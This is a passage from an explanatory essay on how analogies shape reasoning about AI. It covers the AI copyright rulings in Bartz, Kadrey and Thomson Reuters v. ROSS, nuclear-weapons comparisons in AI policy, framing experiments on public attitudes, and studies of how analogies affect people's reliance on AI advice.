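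Chhabria explained the harm with examples instead of another analogy. If AI-written biographies flooded the market, Robert Caro's *Master of the Senate*, a famous book about Lyndon Johnson, would probably keep its readers, but lesser-known books about Johnson would lose some of theirs. A flood of AI-written novels might also keep the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed, even though Christie's own books would still sell.

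### Matching the parts

The table compares the two activities, using the judges' descriptions of how companies train models.

| | Teaching children to write | Training a model |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Books that somebody bought or lent | Millions of books, some bought and some pirated |
| Method | Reading and practising | Predicting missing words, billions or trillions of times |
| Copies made along the way | Few or none | Too many for Anthropic to estimate |
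| What remains afterwards | Vocabulary, techniques, a few remembered passages | Statistical patterns and, Alsup assumed, near-verbatim copies |
| Result | New writing | New writing |
| Who can use the skill | The child | Anyone with access to the model |
| What one person can then produce | Perhaps a few dozen books in a lifetime | As many books as they like |

The comparison works, at least in outline, for the question of purpose. Children and models both start with other people's writing and can then produce something new. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* did not claim that Claude had given users copies of their books, and Anthropic had added software to prevent this. The difference in method matters less here, because what counts is whether the result serves a different purpose from the original book.

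The row about copies is more of a problem. Copyright restricts copying, not reading, and a child can learn from a library book without copying any of it. The comparison can explain why learning from a book doesn't wrong its author, but not why a company may copy the book to train a model. To justify the copying, Alsup needed the separate argument that copies are acceptable when they serve a transformative purpose.

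Chhabria agreed that training was highly transformative, but he rejected the comparison with human learners on this question too. In *Kadrey*, a group of law professors who supported the authors argued that a model trained on a book does much the same as a person reading it, so Meta was using the books for their ordinary purpose. Chhabria replied that people do not read by guessing missing words trillions of times. He also contrasted Meta with a professor who copies a book for one student, because Meta had built a tool that anybody could use to write.

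So the professors used the comparison to support authors, while Alsup used it to support an AI company. Chhabria weighed the number of people who can use a model both for and against Meta. He thought it made Meta's purpose more transformative, because a tool for everyone could multiply creative work far more than teaching individuals does. But he also thought the amount people could write with such a tool was the main reason to expect harm to the market.

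Suppose a school teaches 1,000 children to write well, and ten of them become novelists who each publish one book a year. Together they add ten novels a year to the market, while one person who uses a model to publish a novel every day adds 365. The ten novelists are also the kind of people copyright is meant to encourage, and they probably buy other people's novels.

### Whether the difference matters in law

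Alsup assumed that AI would produce an explosion of writing, but he thought the volume was legally irrelevant. He and Chhabria disagreed over whether competition counts as market harm when the competing books copy nothing that copyright protects.

The law professor Matthew Sag and other scholars who supported Meta argued that a model's output counts as harming the market only if it reproduces protected work or comes very close to it. Chhabria answered that a reader who buys an AI-written romance instead of a human-written one has still replaced one with the other. He accepted that courts had seldom worried about such indirect competition, but said this was because they had usually compared an original with a single later work.

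Both judges also addressed *Sega v. Accolade*, a 1992 decision that let a company copy a console maker's code to learn how to make compatible games. Alsup cited it to show that copyright law does not protect authors against competition. Chhabria thought the case was different because Accolade's games gained nothing from the creative expression in the code, whereas models write better because of the expression in the books.

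If Alsup is right about the law, the volume of competing work is one of the many harmless differences between children and models, but if Chhabria is right, it is a hidden difference that could change the result. The comparison can't settle which judge is right, because it doesn't show why the law allows competition from former pupils. Perhaps the law never counts competition of this kind, in which case AI companies benefit from the same rule. Or perhaps former pupils have never written enough to discourage other authors, a reason that may not apply to AI.

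In *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message*, the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, calls Alsup's comparison absurd because of AI's speed, scale and ability to memorise and reproduce works. Speed and scale are strong objections if Chhabria is right about the law. The objection about reproducing works is weaker in this case because the authors had not claimed that Claude reproduced their books.

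### A ruling for Meta all the same

Chhabria rejected the comparison but still ruled that Meta's training was fair use. The authors' two main arguments, that Llama could reproduce passages from their books and that Meta had deprived them of licence fees, both failed. Nobody had got Llama to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the books, even with prompts designed to extract the text. The authors had barely mentioned the possibility of a flood of competing works.

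Meta's expert, however, had found no discernible effect on the authors' sales shortly after Llama 3 came out in April 2024. Chhabria listed what the authors had needed to show but had not: whether Llama could write whole books, whether AI-written books competed with theirs in particular, how many sales they might lose, and how much of that loss would result from training on copyrighted books.

For example, suppose AI-written romances would reduce a novelist's sales by 20 per cent, but a model trained only on out-of-copyright books would have reduced them by 15 per cent anyway. The copying would then account for only 5 of the 20 percentage points.

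Chhabria admitted that his conclusion might be "in significant tension with reality". He expected training on copyrighted books without permission to be illegal in most cases, but he based this on a general understanding of AI and said courts must decide on evidence. Identifying what was wrong with the analogy did not show how large the harm was, and it did not change the result, since both judges found the training to be fair use.

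### An editor compared to a sculptor

*Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* involved a simpler AI system and a different analogy. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short statements of the points of law in a court's opinion. ROSS, a start-up, wanted to train a competing search engine, but Thomson Reuters refused to license its material. ROSS then bought about 25,000 memos of legal questions and answers from another company, whose lawyers had used Westlaw's headnotes to write the questions.

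Nobody owns the copyright in a court's opinion, so the court had to decide whether a headnote that closely follows an opinion is original enough to be copyrighted. In 2023 Judge Stephanos Bibas thought this depended on how much the two texts overlapped, and left the question for a jury. Bibas (2025), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, explains that he changed his mind after comparing the editor to a sculptor. The opinion is like a block of marble, which has no copyright, and the headnote is like the statue the editor makes by choosing what to keep and what to cut away. Bibas concludes that even a headnote that repeats a court's sentence word for word is original, because an editor chose that sentence.

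The analogy draws attention to selection, which Bibas thought originality depended on. But a block of marble does not contain a finished statue, whereas the opinion already contains the sentence a judge wrote. This difference mattered when Bibas had to decide whether ROSS had copied the headnotes. Someone who makes a replica of a statue has plainly copied the statue, but a lawyer who repeats a sentence that appears in both a headnote and an opinion could have taken it from either.

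Bibas compared 2,830 headnotes one by one with the opinions and with ROSS's questions, and found that ROSS had infringed 2,243. For each of those, the question closely followed the headnote but not the opinion. He did not rule against ROSS on any headnote that copied an opinion verbatim, although the sculptor analogy had persuaded him that even those were original.

He also dropped a comparison with *Sega* and a similar decision, which he had relied on in 2023 to conclude that ROSS's copying might be transformative. On rereading them, he decided that the companies in those cases had needed to copy computer code to reach functions that copyright doesn't protect, whereas ROSS could have written its own questions or paid someone to write them without using the headnotes. He rejected ROSS's fair use defence, partly because its product would compete with Westlaw.

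Bibas also counted possible harm to a market for selling headnotes as training data. Alsup and Chhabria later refused to count harm to the same kind of market for books. Chhabria thought counting such harm was circular, because any copier who doesn't pay deprives the owner of a fee for that copying.

The authors in *Bartz* cited Bibas's decision to support their argument that computers should not be free to do whatever people do. Alsup replied that ROSS's system was not generative, meaning it found existing text and did not write any. That difference is a good reason not to treat ROSS as a close precedent for Claude, but it doesn't answer the authors' objection that a computer differs from a person.

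### The appeal

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, upheld Bibas's ruling. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*, the Third Circuit was the first US appeals court to address whether AI training can be fair use. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court that ROSS had presented the dispute as being about the future of legal AI, but that it was "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

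The judges had taken the same approach at the hearing in June. Law360's *4 Key Takeaways From 3rd Circ. Arguments Over AI Training* describes them asking what ROSS had copied, why, and whether its product competed with the original. ROSS had run advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, its prices were similar, and some law firms had switched. From this evidence, the court could see without the schoolchildren analogy that the two search tools did much the same job for the same customers.

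That approach is harder to apply to a system that can write a novel, translate a letter or draft a contract. Montgomery-Reeves pointed out that ROSS's system was not generative and only returned passages from existing opinions, so the ruling does not settle the disagreement between Alsup and Chhabria. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expected the parties in pending AI cases to test the ruling's reasoning almost immediately.

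Legal commentators disagree about the ruling. Tushnet (2025), in *A couple of Third Circuit amicus briefs*, had announced a brief in which she and four other law professors, including Sag, argued to the court that training is fair use. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, sees the decision as a warning to generative AI companies.

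Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's treatment of fair use and of merger, the rule that copyright does not cover wording when an idea can hardly be put any other way. Merger may also be a weakness in the sculptor analogy, because a sculptor can carve countless statues from one block, but there may be only a few accurate ways to state a point of law in a sentence. Bibas had considered and rejected this defence because he thought there were many ways to state such a point.

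### What the written reasons added

Unlike a question about an electric circuit, the question before these judges has no agreed correct answer to score them against. The Supreme Court could settle whether competition from AI-written books counts as market harm, but its answer would be binding even if its reasoning were poor. Researchers can at least check the factual beliefs behind a decision. The schoolchildren comparison did not leave Alsup with a false belief about how many books AI would produce, because he had accepted the authors' prediction. He may have had no view on how many authors would stop writing, since he thought the law made that irrelevant.

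Readers can tell that Judge Alsup considered how fast a model can write only because he wrote down his assumptions. If he had said only that training is like teaching children, he would have seemed to overlook that speed. Jurors usually give a verdict without reasons, so if they misunderstand a DNA match, their mistake is much harder to find.

A judge's written reasons are imperfect evidence of how an analogy affected the decision, because the judge may have decided first and looked for a persuasive comparison afterwards, as some historians suspect officials of doing. Bibas's opinion is better evidence than most, because he publicly reversed himself and said the sculptor analogy made the point clear. But he also said that he had studied the case materials more closely before the trial date, and this closer study could have changed his mind without any analogy.

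Readers also benefit from seeing both sides use the same comparison. Someone who read only Alsup's order might conclude that comparing models with human learners obviously favours AI companies. The law professors in *Kadrey* used the comparison to support authors, so a reader who sees both arguments has to look at what it leaves out, such as the copying and the volume of new work. Researchers who propose that AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge similarly hope that hearing opposing arguments will help the judge notice what one side omits.

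Luck played a part in these cases. Two judges happened to decide similar lawsuits in the same week, and one of them, Chhabria, developed the argument about competing books largely without help from the authors' lawyers. The next authors who sue can use his list of unanswered questions to decide what evidence to collect, starting with sales figures for the kinds of books that people now use AI to write.

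## AI compared with nuclear weapons and other familiar things in policy debates

Officials and company heads often compare AI with nuclear weapons in a phrase, whereas the copyright judges explained their comparisons in enough detail for other judges to answer them. In *U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", as Gibbons (2026) reports in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. His department also posted that AI "is the next Manhattan Project" and that the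 United States would win, according to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*.

Other people use nuclear comparisons to argue for restraint. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) gives two examples. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that countries don't divert it to weapons. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested an AI equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates American nuclear power plants. According to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also pointed to the IAEA as a guide.

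A listener who accepts that AI is like nuclear technology still doesn't know whether to speed up its development, inspect it or license it. Comparing AI to the Manhattan Project is a reason to hurry only for someone who thinks of AI as a weapon that a rival might build first. Someone who thinks of a nuclear power plant instead will want safety checks, even if that means waiting.

### Matching AI to the bomb

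*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. For each of five relations that matter to policy, the table gives one conclusion an official could safely carry over from nuclear weapons to AI and one she could not.

| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI | Carries over | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce materials | Enriched uranium, plutonium | Advanced chips | Controlling supply limits who can build the technology | Controlling supply limits how many copies exist |
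| Verification | Inspectors can measure materials | Inspectors can count chips but can't easily tell what software will do | Limit things that inspectors can check | Inspectors can separate peaceful systems from harmful ones |
| State control | Governments own the weapons | Companies build most leading models | Governments can demand tight security | Governments already decide what gets built |
| Public release | Nobody releases a bomb to the public | Anyone may be able to use a model | Little | The threat of retaliation prevents misuse |
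| Concentrated authority | A president can order a launch alone | A company head can order a release | One person should not decide alone | The decision must take minutes |

Klyman and Piliero consider dependence on scarce materials the one important similarity between nuclear weapons and AI that helps people who want to control both. A country can't make a bomb without enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, and a company can't train an advanced model without large numbers of specialised chips. The United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply of this computing power. An official who wants to slow a rival's training of new models can therefore reach a sensible conclusion by comparing chips to uranium.

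The comparison is much less useful once somebody has trained the model. Uranium for ten bombs makes ten bombs, but a trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that people can copy as often as they like. According to Hatz, supporters of chip controls acknowledge this difference, and also that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive. Klyman and Piliero add that people can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by training it a little further. An official deciding whether a company may publish its weights could easily overlook all this if she thinks of chips as uranium. (Chip controls would still do something after publication, because it takes many chips to run many copies at once.)

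Verification was already difficult with nuclear weapons. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, draws warnings for AI from a dispute in early 1963 between the United States and the Soviet Union over a ban on all nuclear tests. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets would accept no more than three. That summer the two countries agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance, but not underground. Some AI researchers propose a similar compromise. One of the studies Hatz reviews argues that checking an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking a nuclear one if inspectors concentrated on chips.

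But counting chips doesn't show what a model is for. Klyman and Piliero point out that a system that helps scientists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, whereas they see a hard line between peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology. That line is less firm than they suggest, because the centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactors can enrich it further for a bomb. Even so, an inspector can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, and AI inspectors have no comparable number. Most reactors use fuel with less than 5 per cent of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while a weapon typically uses about 90 per cent.

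The Manhattan Project comparison is weakest on state control. Nobody was going to build an atomic bomb for profit in 1942, so the government had to pay for it. Klyman and Piliero report that in 2023 companies built 51 notable AI models and governments built two. A government AI programme would have to add something that investors don't already provide, such as better protection against spies.

Toby Ord's study of the Manhattan Project, one of the works in Hatz's review, describes how Soviet spies got past the project's security. Ord concludes that even with similar precautions, rival AI teams would stay close behind the leader, which would leave little time for safety research. An official who knew this history might doubt that a race would give the United States a long lead.

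Gibbons cites two experts who argue that nothing in the nuclear world resembles publicly releasing a powerful AI tool that anyone can use and improve. The harm may come later, when some users turn it to cyberattacks or biological weapons. A government can threaten to retaliate against a country that launches a missile, but it may never find out who misused a model. Klyman and Piliero think research on dangerous germs is a better analogy for public release, and would require companies to assess an advanced model's risks in secure facilities before releasing it.

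Gibbons finds the comparison more helpful for showing how much power one person can hold. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can make a decision that might eventually harm millions of people. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree. The usual argument for letting one person decide is that incoming missiles would leave only minutes to respond. A company releasing a model has no such deadline, although it may feel pressure from competitors to act as if it did. The case for a second opinion is therefore stronger for AI than for a retaliatory nuclear strike.

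### A defence that doesn't depend on similarity

Hatz accepts most of these differences but defends the analogy. She argues that scholars use it in three ways that require only a little similarity between AI and nuclear technology.

People debating AI policy have borrowed concepts from nuclear strategy, for instance. In the Cold War, each superpower knew that launching a nuclear attack would lead to its own destruction. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors adapted this idea to AI as "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". A country that tried to dominate others with superintelligent AI would expect its rivals to attack the data centres it depended on, and might therefore not try. Another study combined nuclear arms races and competition for patents in one model. In that model, spending on safety can increase the danger because it encourages people to deploy less mature systems sooner.

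Scholars also look for mistakes to avoid in nuclear history. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. One study in the review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and warns that countries behind in AI will not accept an agreement that locks in somebody else's lead. Hatz thinks it is useful even to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Many of the works she reviews discuss an IAEA for AI, and most of those stress the idea's limitations, including the IAEA's trouble enforcing its rules.

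The third use of the nuclear analogy is to make bold proposals easier to discuss. After the atomic bomb, governments seriously considered giving up a technology just used to win a war, so an international monopoly on advanced chips may seem less absurd to people who know this history.

Her argument is convincing for scholars, who can spend twenty pages on where a comparison fails. But somebody who hears "Manhattan Project 2" in a speech doesn't hear about the differences, so he can't learn from them. Making bold proposals respectable is also an advantage only when the proposals are good, and the same history gave respectability to the commission's bold call for a race.

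Hatz selected works that drew explicitly on nuclear history and made recommendations about AI, so their writers unsurprisingly found that history useful. She did not test whether officials who read these works made better decisions. She does show that nuclear history includes much more than the bomb. Some of the newer works are about power plants. One of their recommendations, which doesn't depend on AI being a weapon, is that AI developers should have to show that certain risks are below a limit set in advance.

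### What the critics would do instead

AI Frontiers argues that the basic problem with comparing AI to nuclear weapons is that AI is a general-purpose technology. A government can try to keep nuclear weapons away from nearly everyone because hardly anyone has a good use for one. A hospital, a bank and a school may all have good uses for an AI model, and the comparison leaves out what they would lose if they couldn't have it.

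Klyman and Piliero doubt that anyone can contain AI itself, so they would concentrate on limiting what countries do with it. In 2015, for example, the American and Chinese presidents promised not to steal intellectual property by hacking, although neither country could stop the other from learning to hack. An earlier agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union restricted dangerous manoeuvres at sea without limiting ships. Klyman and Piliero expect such rules to last longer because they don't depend on a particular technology. But a promise between governments doesn't bind a criminal who has downloaded a model.

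They still draw on nuclear history, suggesting that the United States and China could share safety technology, as the Americans shared the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Hatz describes a study of such cases, which found that sharing complex safety technology requires a great deal of trust because each side may reveal secrets. A method for making an AI model safe may be harder to share than a lock, because it might also show a rival how the model works.

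Gibbons argues mainly that the US government needs time and space to deal with the threats from advanced AI, which would be hard to find in a programme whose purpose is to race. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is more urgent and should come before international agreements. A country without rules for its own AI companies will struggle to promise other countries what those companies will do.

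*Today's AI Threat*, a commentary from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, compares AI to nuclear winter, the cooling and crop failures that might follow a nuclear war, rather than to the war itself. It presents AI as a disruption that spreads through connected systems in ways that are hard to predict. An official who imagines an explosion will look for the one event to prevent. Imagining failing harvests may lead her to look for systems that need a backup instead, but she can't judge from either image how likely the damage is.

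### Fifty-four other comparisons

Matthijs Maas's survey for the Institute for Law & AI, *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, covers 55 analogies, including nuclear weapons. He sorts them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what people use it for, or what side effects it has. The table shows what conclusions an official might draw from a few of them.

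| AI as | Draws attention to | Policy it suggests | What an official might overlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| A product | Defects that hurt customers | Product safety rules | Dangers during development |
| The new electricity | Uses throughout the economy | Wide access | Deliberate misuse |
| Autocomplete | Errors and repeated patterns | Checking what it writes | How much it can do |
| An alien mind | Behaviour nobody understands | Caution | The companies that build it |
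| A nuclear weapon | Military advantage, catastrophe | Secrecy, control of materials | Ordinary uses, free copying |

Maas discusses the analogy of AI as a product. Officials who use it can apply existing laws, but those laws may not cover risks that arise before a company sells anything. They are also poorly suited to harms to fundamental rights, which are hard to describe as injuries to a consumer.

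Some comparisons are easy to miss because they appear as proposals to model a new institution on an existing one. Proposing an International Atomic Energy Agency for AI implies that AI is dangerous and that inspectors can find it. Proposing an AI version of CERN, the European physics laboratory, implies that the main problem is paying for expensive research. An AI version of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change would summarise the evidence, which makes sense if governments mainly need to agree on the facts. Maas argues that such models affect whether people think a new organisation is necessary or even possible.

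He writes that an analogy can't be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That may be true of the comparison itself, but people can still draw false conclusions from it. For example, an official might wrongly believe that a ban on chip exports will recall a published model.

Maas cites a 2011 experiment on how metaphors affect policy preferences, though he doesn't claim that metaphors decide policy. People read about crime described as either a "beast" or a "virus". Law enforcement was the more popular answer in both groups, but those who read about a beast were more likely to recommend it, and those who read about a virus put more emphasis on measures like those used in public health.

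### Experiments with descriptions of AI

Researchers have also run framing experiments about AI, in which people read or watch different descriptions and then answer the same questions. Three recent projects recruited members of the American public and mostly measured their attitudes and beliefs. None tested officials or compared the nuclear analogy with a plain description of the same risks.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI as though it were human affects what people think of it. They analysed answers from 815 people, most of whom read seven or eight pages about either language models or the systems that recommend films and products. One version of the text on language models said that nobody fully understands how they "think", and the other that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".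 Before and after reading, participants answered questions about, for example, who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it and whether it is good for society.

The wording made little difference. Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors, which show how many times better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. When they combined the data for the two technologies, the evidence favoured little or no effect on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. The study tested only a single reading session, so its results don't rule out a gradual change in people who read such language every day.

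A fifth group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks, one of which said that AI might soon "rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". Their opinion of AI's effect on society became more negative, and they became less confident that testing can make AI safe. The data fitted a change about 147,000 times better than no change for the first view, and 37 times better for the second. The results were inconclusive on whether the articles changed their views about people losing control of AI, even though such warnings often raise that risk.

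The nuclear comparison was one sentence among several pages of warnings, so nobody can say how much it contributed. In the safety testing result, the apparent loss of confidence could be due to harder questions the second time, because participants answered different questions on that topic before and after reading, and this part of the analysis had no comparison group. As with other attitude surveys, it is also unclear whether the changes were an improvement.

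The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports research on 8,255 people. The institute, which advises campaigners on how to talk about social issues, wanted people to understand that AI can reproduce society's biases. In three surveys between July 2022 and March 2023, 7,867 adults either read a short message or went straight to the questions. The messages in the first and third surveys included metaphors in which AI "amplifies" bias like a loudspeaker, echoes bias, shreds data and tapes it back together, or mines data.

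Compared with a control group that read nothing, people who read that AI amplifies bias agreed about 4 per cent less with the claim that AI is unbiased, and about 4 per cent more with the claim that biased AI causes harm. These differences are small, and the metaphor may not have caused them, because the message also stated that biased data lead to real harm. A fair test would have given the control group the same facts without the metaphor.

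The echo metaphor came closer to such a test because it appeared in two versions. Agreement that biased generative AI causes harm rose by about 2 per cent when AI was said to echo the biases of society, and by 6.5 per cent when it was said to echo the interests of powerful people. Since both versions used the same metaphor, the difference presumably came from the mention of powerful people. Hou and colleagues similarly suggest that the substance of a text matters more than its style.

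Some of the institute's questions have right answers, such as whether the results of AI are always accurate (they are not). Others measured support for policies, such as a new federal department for AI, and agreement with those shows only that a message was persuasive. In a pilot survey of 250 people, the institute also found that a one-sentence definition of AI, as a computer process for finding patterns in data, improved people's answers to questions about what AI is and does. Most of the definitions it tested contained no metaphor.

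### Companions, tools and machines

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) came closest to measuring a decision. In November 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 470 people to watch no video or one of three videos under five minutes long. The videos presented language models as machines with internal mechanisms, tools for particular tasks or companions. Everyone then rated to what extent language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired.

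On a seven-point scale, people who had watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The difference remained when the researchers left out the capacities the video mentioned, so people seem to have inferred more than the video told them, as Gentner's account of analogy predicts. The difference appeared again nine months later with 604 new participants.

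However, people trusted what language models write more after the tool video (4.77) than after the companion video (4.31). People who think a system has something like feelings may also think it can be moody or mistaken, whereas they expect a tool to work. Critics who worry that human-like descriptions lead to too much trust may be overlooking the same risk from describing AI as a tool, which sounds more sober.

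People who watched any of the videos were also more confident in their ratings than those who watched none (4.95 versus 4.47), although the average ratings were about the same. The students who read single sentences about geology also felt surer after an analogy. The video viewers' extra confidence could be reasonable, since a video about how language models work provides some information.

In the second study, participants also answered eight difficult factual questions with help from an invented AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. Depending on the group, participants gave the same answer as Theta 74 to 77 per cent of the time. The machine video's one noticeable effect was on agreement with the self-contradictory answers. People who had watched it agreed with 57 per cent of them, compared with an average of 62 per cent across all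 groups.

Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of AI as a machine may help people stay alert. But they made half of the self-contradictory answers in their experiment correct, so rejecting more of them would not in itself make anyone more accurate. Outside the experiment, an answer that contradicts itself is probably more likely to be wrong, in which case the extra caution would help.

Many people already have their own metaphors for AI before they watch a video or hear a speech. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked about 12,000 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the sentence "AI is like". They sorted the answers into 20 common metaphors, including a tool, a brain, a god and a thief. These metaphors, together with how human, warm and competent they made AI seem, accounted for about a fifth of the variation in how much people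 trusted AI. The metaphors may not have caused the trust or distrust, since people may call AI a thief because they already distrust it.

An experiment could test the nuclear analogy by asking officials questions that have right answers. Half would hear that advanced chips are like uranium, and half would get a plain account of what the chips do. All would then say whether a ban on chip exports would slow a rival's training of new models, and whether it would stop people from copying a model that is already public. The uranium comparison would probably help with the first question and mislead some officials on the second.

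## AI advice explained by analogy to the people who must accept or reject it

Chen and colleagues measured how often people agreed with an AI system, but an overseer should agree with it only when it is right. Researchers at Delft University of Technology ran two projects to see whether analogies help people do this, one using loan applications and the other photographs of skin lesions.

### Scoring ten decisions

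Suppose a loan officer judges ten applications with help from a system that is right about seven of them. The officer's final answers alone don't show whether the advice changed any decisions, so studies of this kind usually ask for each decision twice, before and after the advice.

| Applications | Her first decision | The advice | Her final decision | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Right | Right | Right | No disagreement |
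| 2 | Wrong | Right | Right | Rightly accepted the advice |
| 2 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| 1 | Right | Wrong | Right | Rightly rejected the advice |
| 1 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |
| 1 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Depends on the method |

She ends with six right decisions, one more than she started with. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) compares the methods researchers have used to score such a record. The traditional method ignores the first decision. By that method, she over-relied in two of the three cases where the system was wrong and under-relied in two of the seven where it was right. But in the last row she would have been wrong without advice, so it seems unfair to blame the system's influence.

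A newer method, from Schemmer and colleagues, counts only the cases in which either the person's first decision or the AI's advice was right, but not both. Relative AI reliance is how often people who were wrong at first corrected their decision after right advice. Relative self-reliance is how often people who were right at first kept their decision after wrong advice.

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{2}{2+2} = 0.5 \qquad \text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{1}{1+1} = 0.5$$

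Under-reliance lowers the relative AI reliance score, and over-reliance lowers the self-reliance score. With perfect judgment about when to listen, she would score 1 on both and get nine applications right. (Nobody could expect her to get the tenth, because the advice confirmed her mistake.)

An officer who accepted all ten pieces of advice would get seven right, one more than her six, but he would not be exercising oversight. He would score 1 for relative AI reliance and 0 for self-reliance. When a system is better than the person checking it, as in both Delft projects, accepting all its advice can look like good judgment if accuracy is the only measure.

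### Loans, weather forecasts and French trains

In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) asked 281 people to approve or reject ten loan applications, using twelve facts such as the applicant's income and credit history. Participants made a first decision and then saw an AI system's advice. Eighty-seven people saw only the advice, 92 also read that the system was 75 per cent accurate, and 102 read both that figure and an analogy for it. Some analogies said the system was about as reliable as the AstraZeneca covid vaccine, while others compared it to the five-day weather forecast or the punctuality of French trains. The system's advice was correct in seven of the ten cases.

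People who read an analogy got 48 per cent of their final decisions right, compared with 55 per cent for those who read only the accuracy figure and 54 per cent for those who read neither. The analogy did not significantly change how often people switched to the system's answer, or either reliance score. All three groups did about as well as they would have by tossing a coin, while accepting every piece of advice would have got them 70 per cent.

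He and colleagues suggest that the comparisons reminded people that the system could be wrong, so they trusted their own judgment, which was worse than the system's. One participant wrote that even weather experts can't always be sure, and that this helped in deciding whether to follow the advice. But that effect should have made people agree with the system less often, and agreement did not drop significantly. Perhaps the people in the analogy group happened to make worse first decisions. Accuracy fell by about seven decisions in a hundred, and it would take another experiment to show that the analogies caused this.

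Trust in the system did not differ between the groups. Within the analogy group, people who knew the subject of their comparison well rated their understanding of the system and their ability to predict it at about 3.3 or 3.4 out of 5, compared with 2.9 or 3.0 among those who hardly knew the subject. The people who knew the subject well also found the analogy far more useful. Their decisions were no better, however, so a familiar analogy seems to have increased only their sense of understanding, as it did for readers of single sentences about geology.

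Explaining the accuracy figure more clearly may do little good if people largely ignore it. In earlier experiments by Yin and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, people agreed with about 75 per cent of a system's answers when they had no accuracy figure. They agreed no more often when told that the system was 60 or 70 per cent accurate, and their agreement rose only to about 80 per cent when told that it was 90 or 95 per cent accurate.

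Even someone who understood the accuracy figure perfectly would have known only how often the system was wrong, not which applications it got wrong. If all you know about an adviser is that it is 75 per cent accurate, you should accept its advice unless you are more than 75 per cent sure of your own answer. Most people judging these loans had no grounds for being that sure, so they should nearly always have accepted the advice. A perfectly successful analogy would therefore have reduced under-reliance but increased over-reliance. To do better, people needed to know what kinds of application the system got wrong, which they could not have learned from a comparison with a train timetable or a weather forecast.

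The percentages in the vaccine comparison also measure different things, which is easy to miss. A vaccine that is 75 per cent effective prevents three-quarters of the illnesses that would otherwise have occurred. If 10 in 100 unvaccinated people fall ill, only two or three in 100 vaccinated people will, whereas the loan system would give bad advice to 25 in 100. One participant called the comparison a strong explanation because "I would get a vaccine with 75% efficacy". That is a sensible decision about vaccines, but it doesn't justify accepting a loan adviser that is wrong a quarter of the time.

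A follow-up study tested whether the choice of analogy mattered. Each of 248 new participants used all three analogies, with four loan applications for each. They knew far more about weather forecasts (5.1 out of 6) than about French trains (1.7), but they relied on the system about as much with both. Because everyone saw analogies, the study could not show whether people would have done better without them.

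### Skin cancer and the beak of a bird

The second Delft project used analogies to explain the reasons for a piece of advice, which is closer to what an overseer needs. In *Opening the Analogical Portal to Explainability*, He, Balayn and colleagues (2024) first paid 100 people online to write six analogies each. The writers filled in templates to explain why a picture showed high-calorie food or a certain kind of room. One writer explained that ice cream is a sign of a high-calorie meal in the same way that a keyboard is a sign of a computer.

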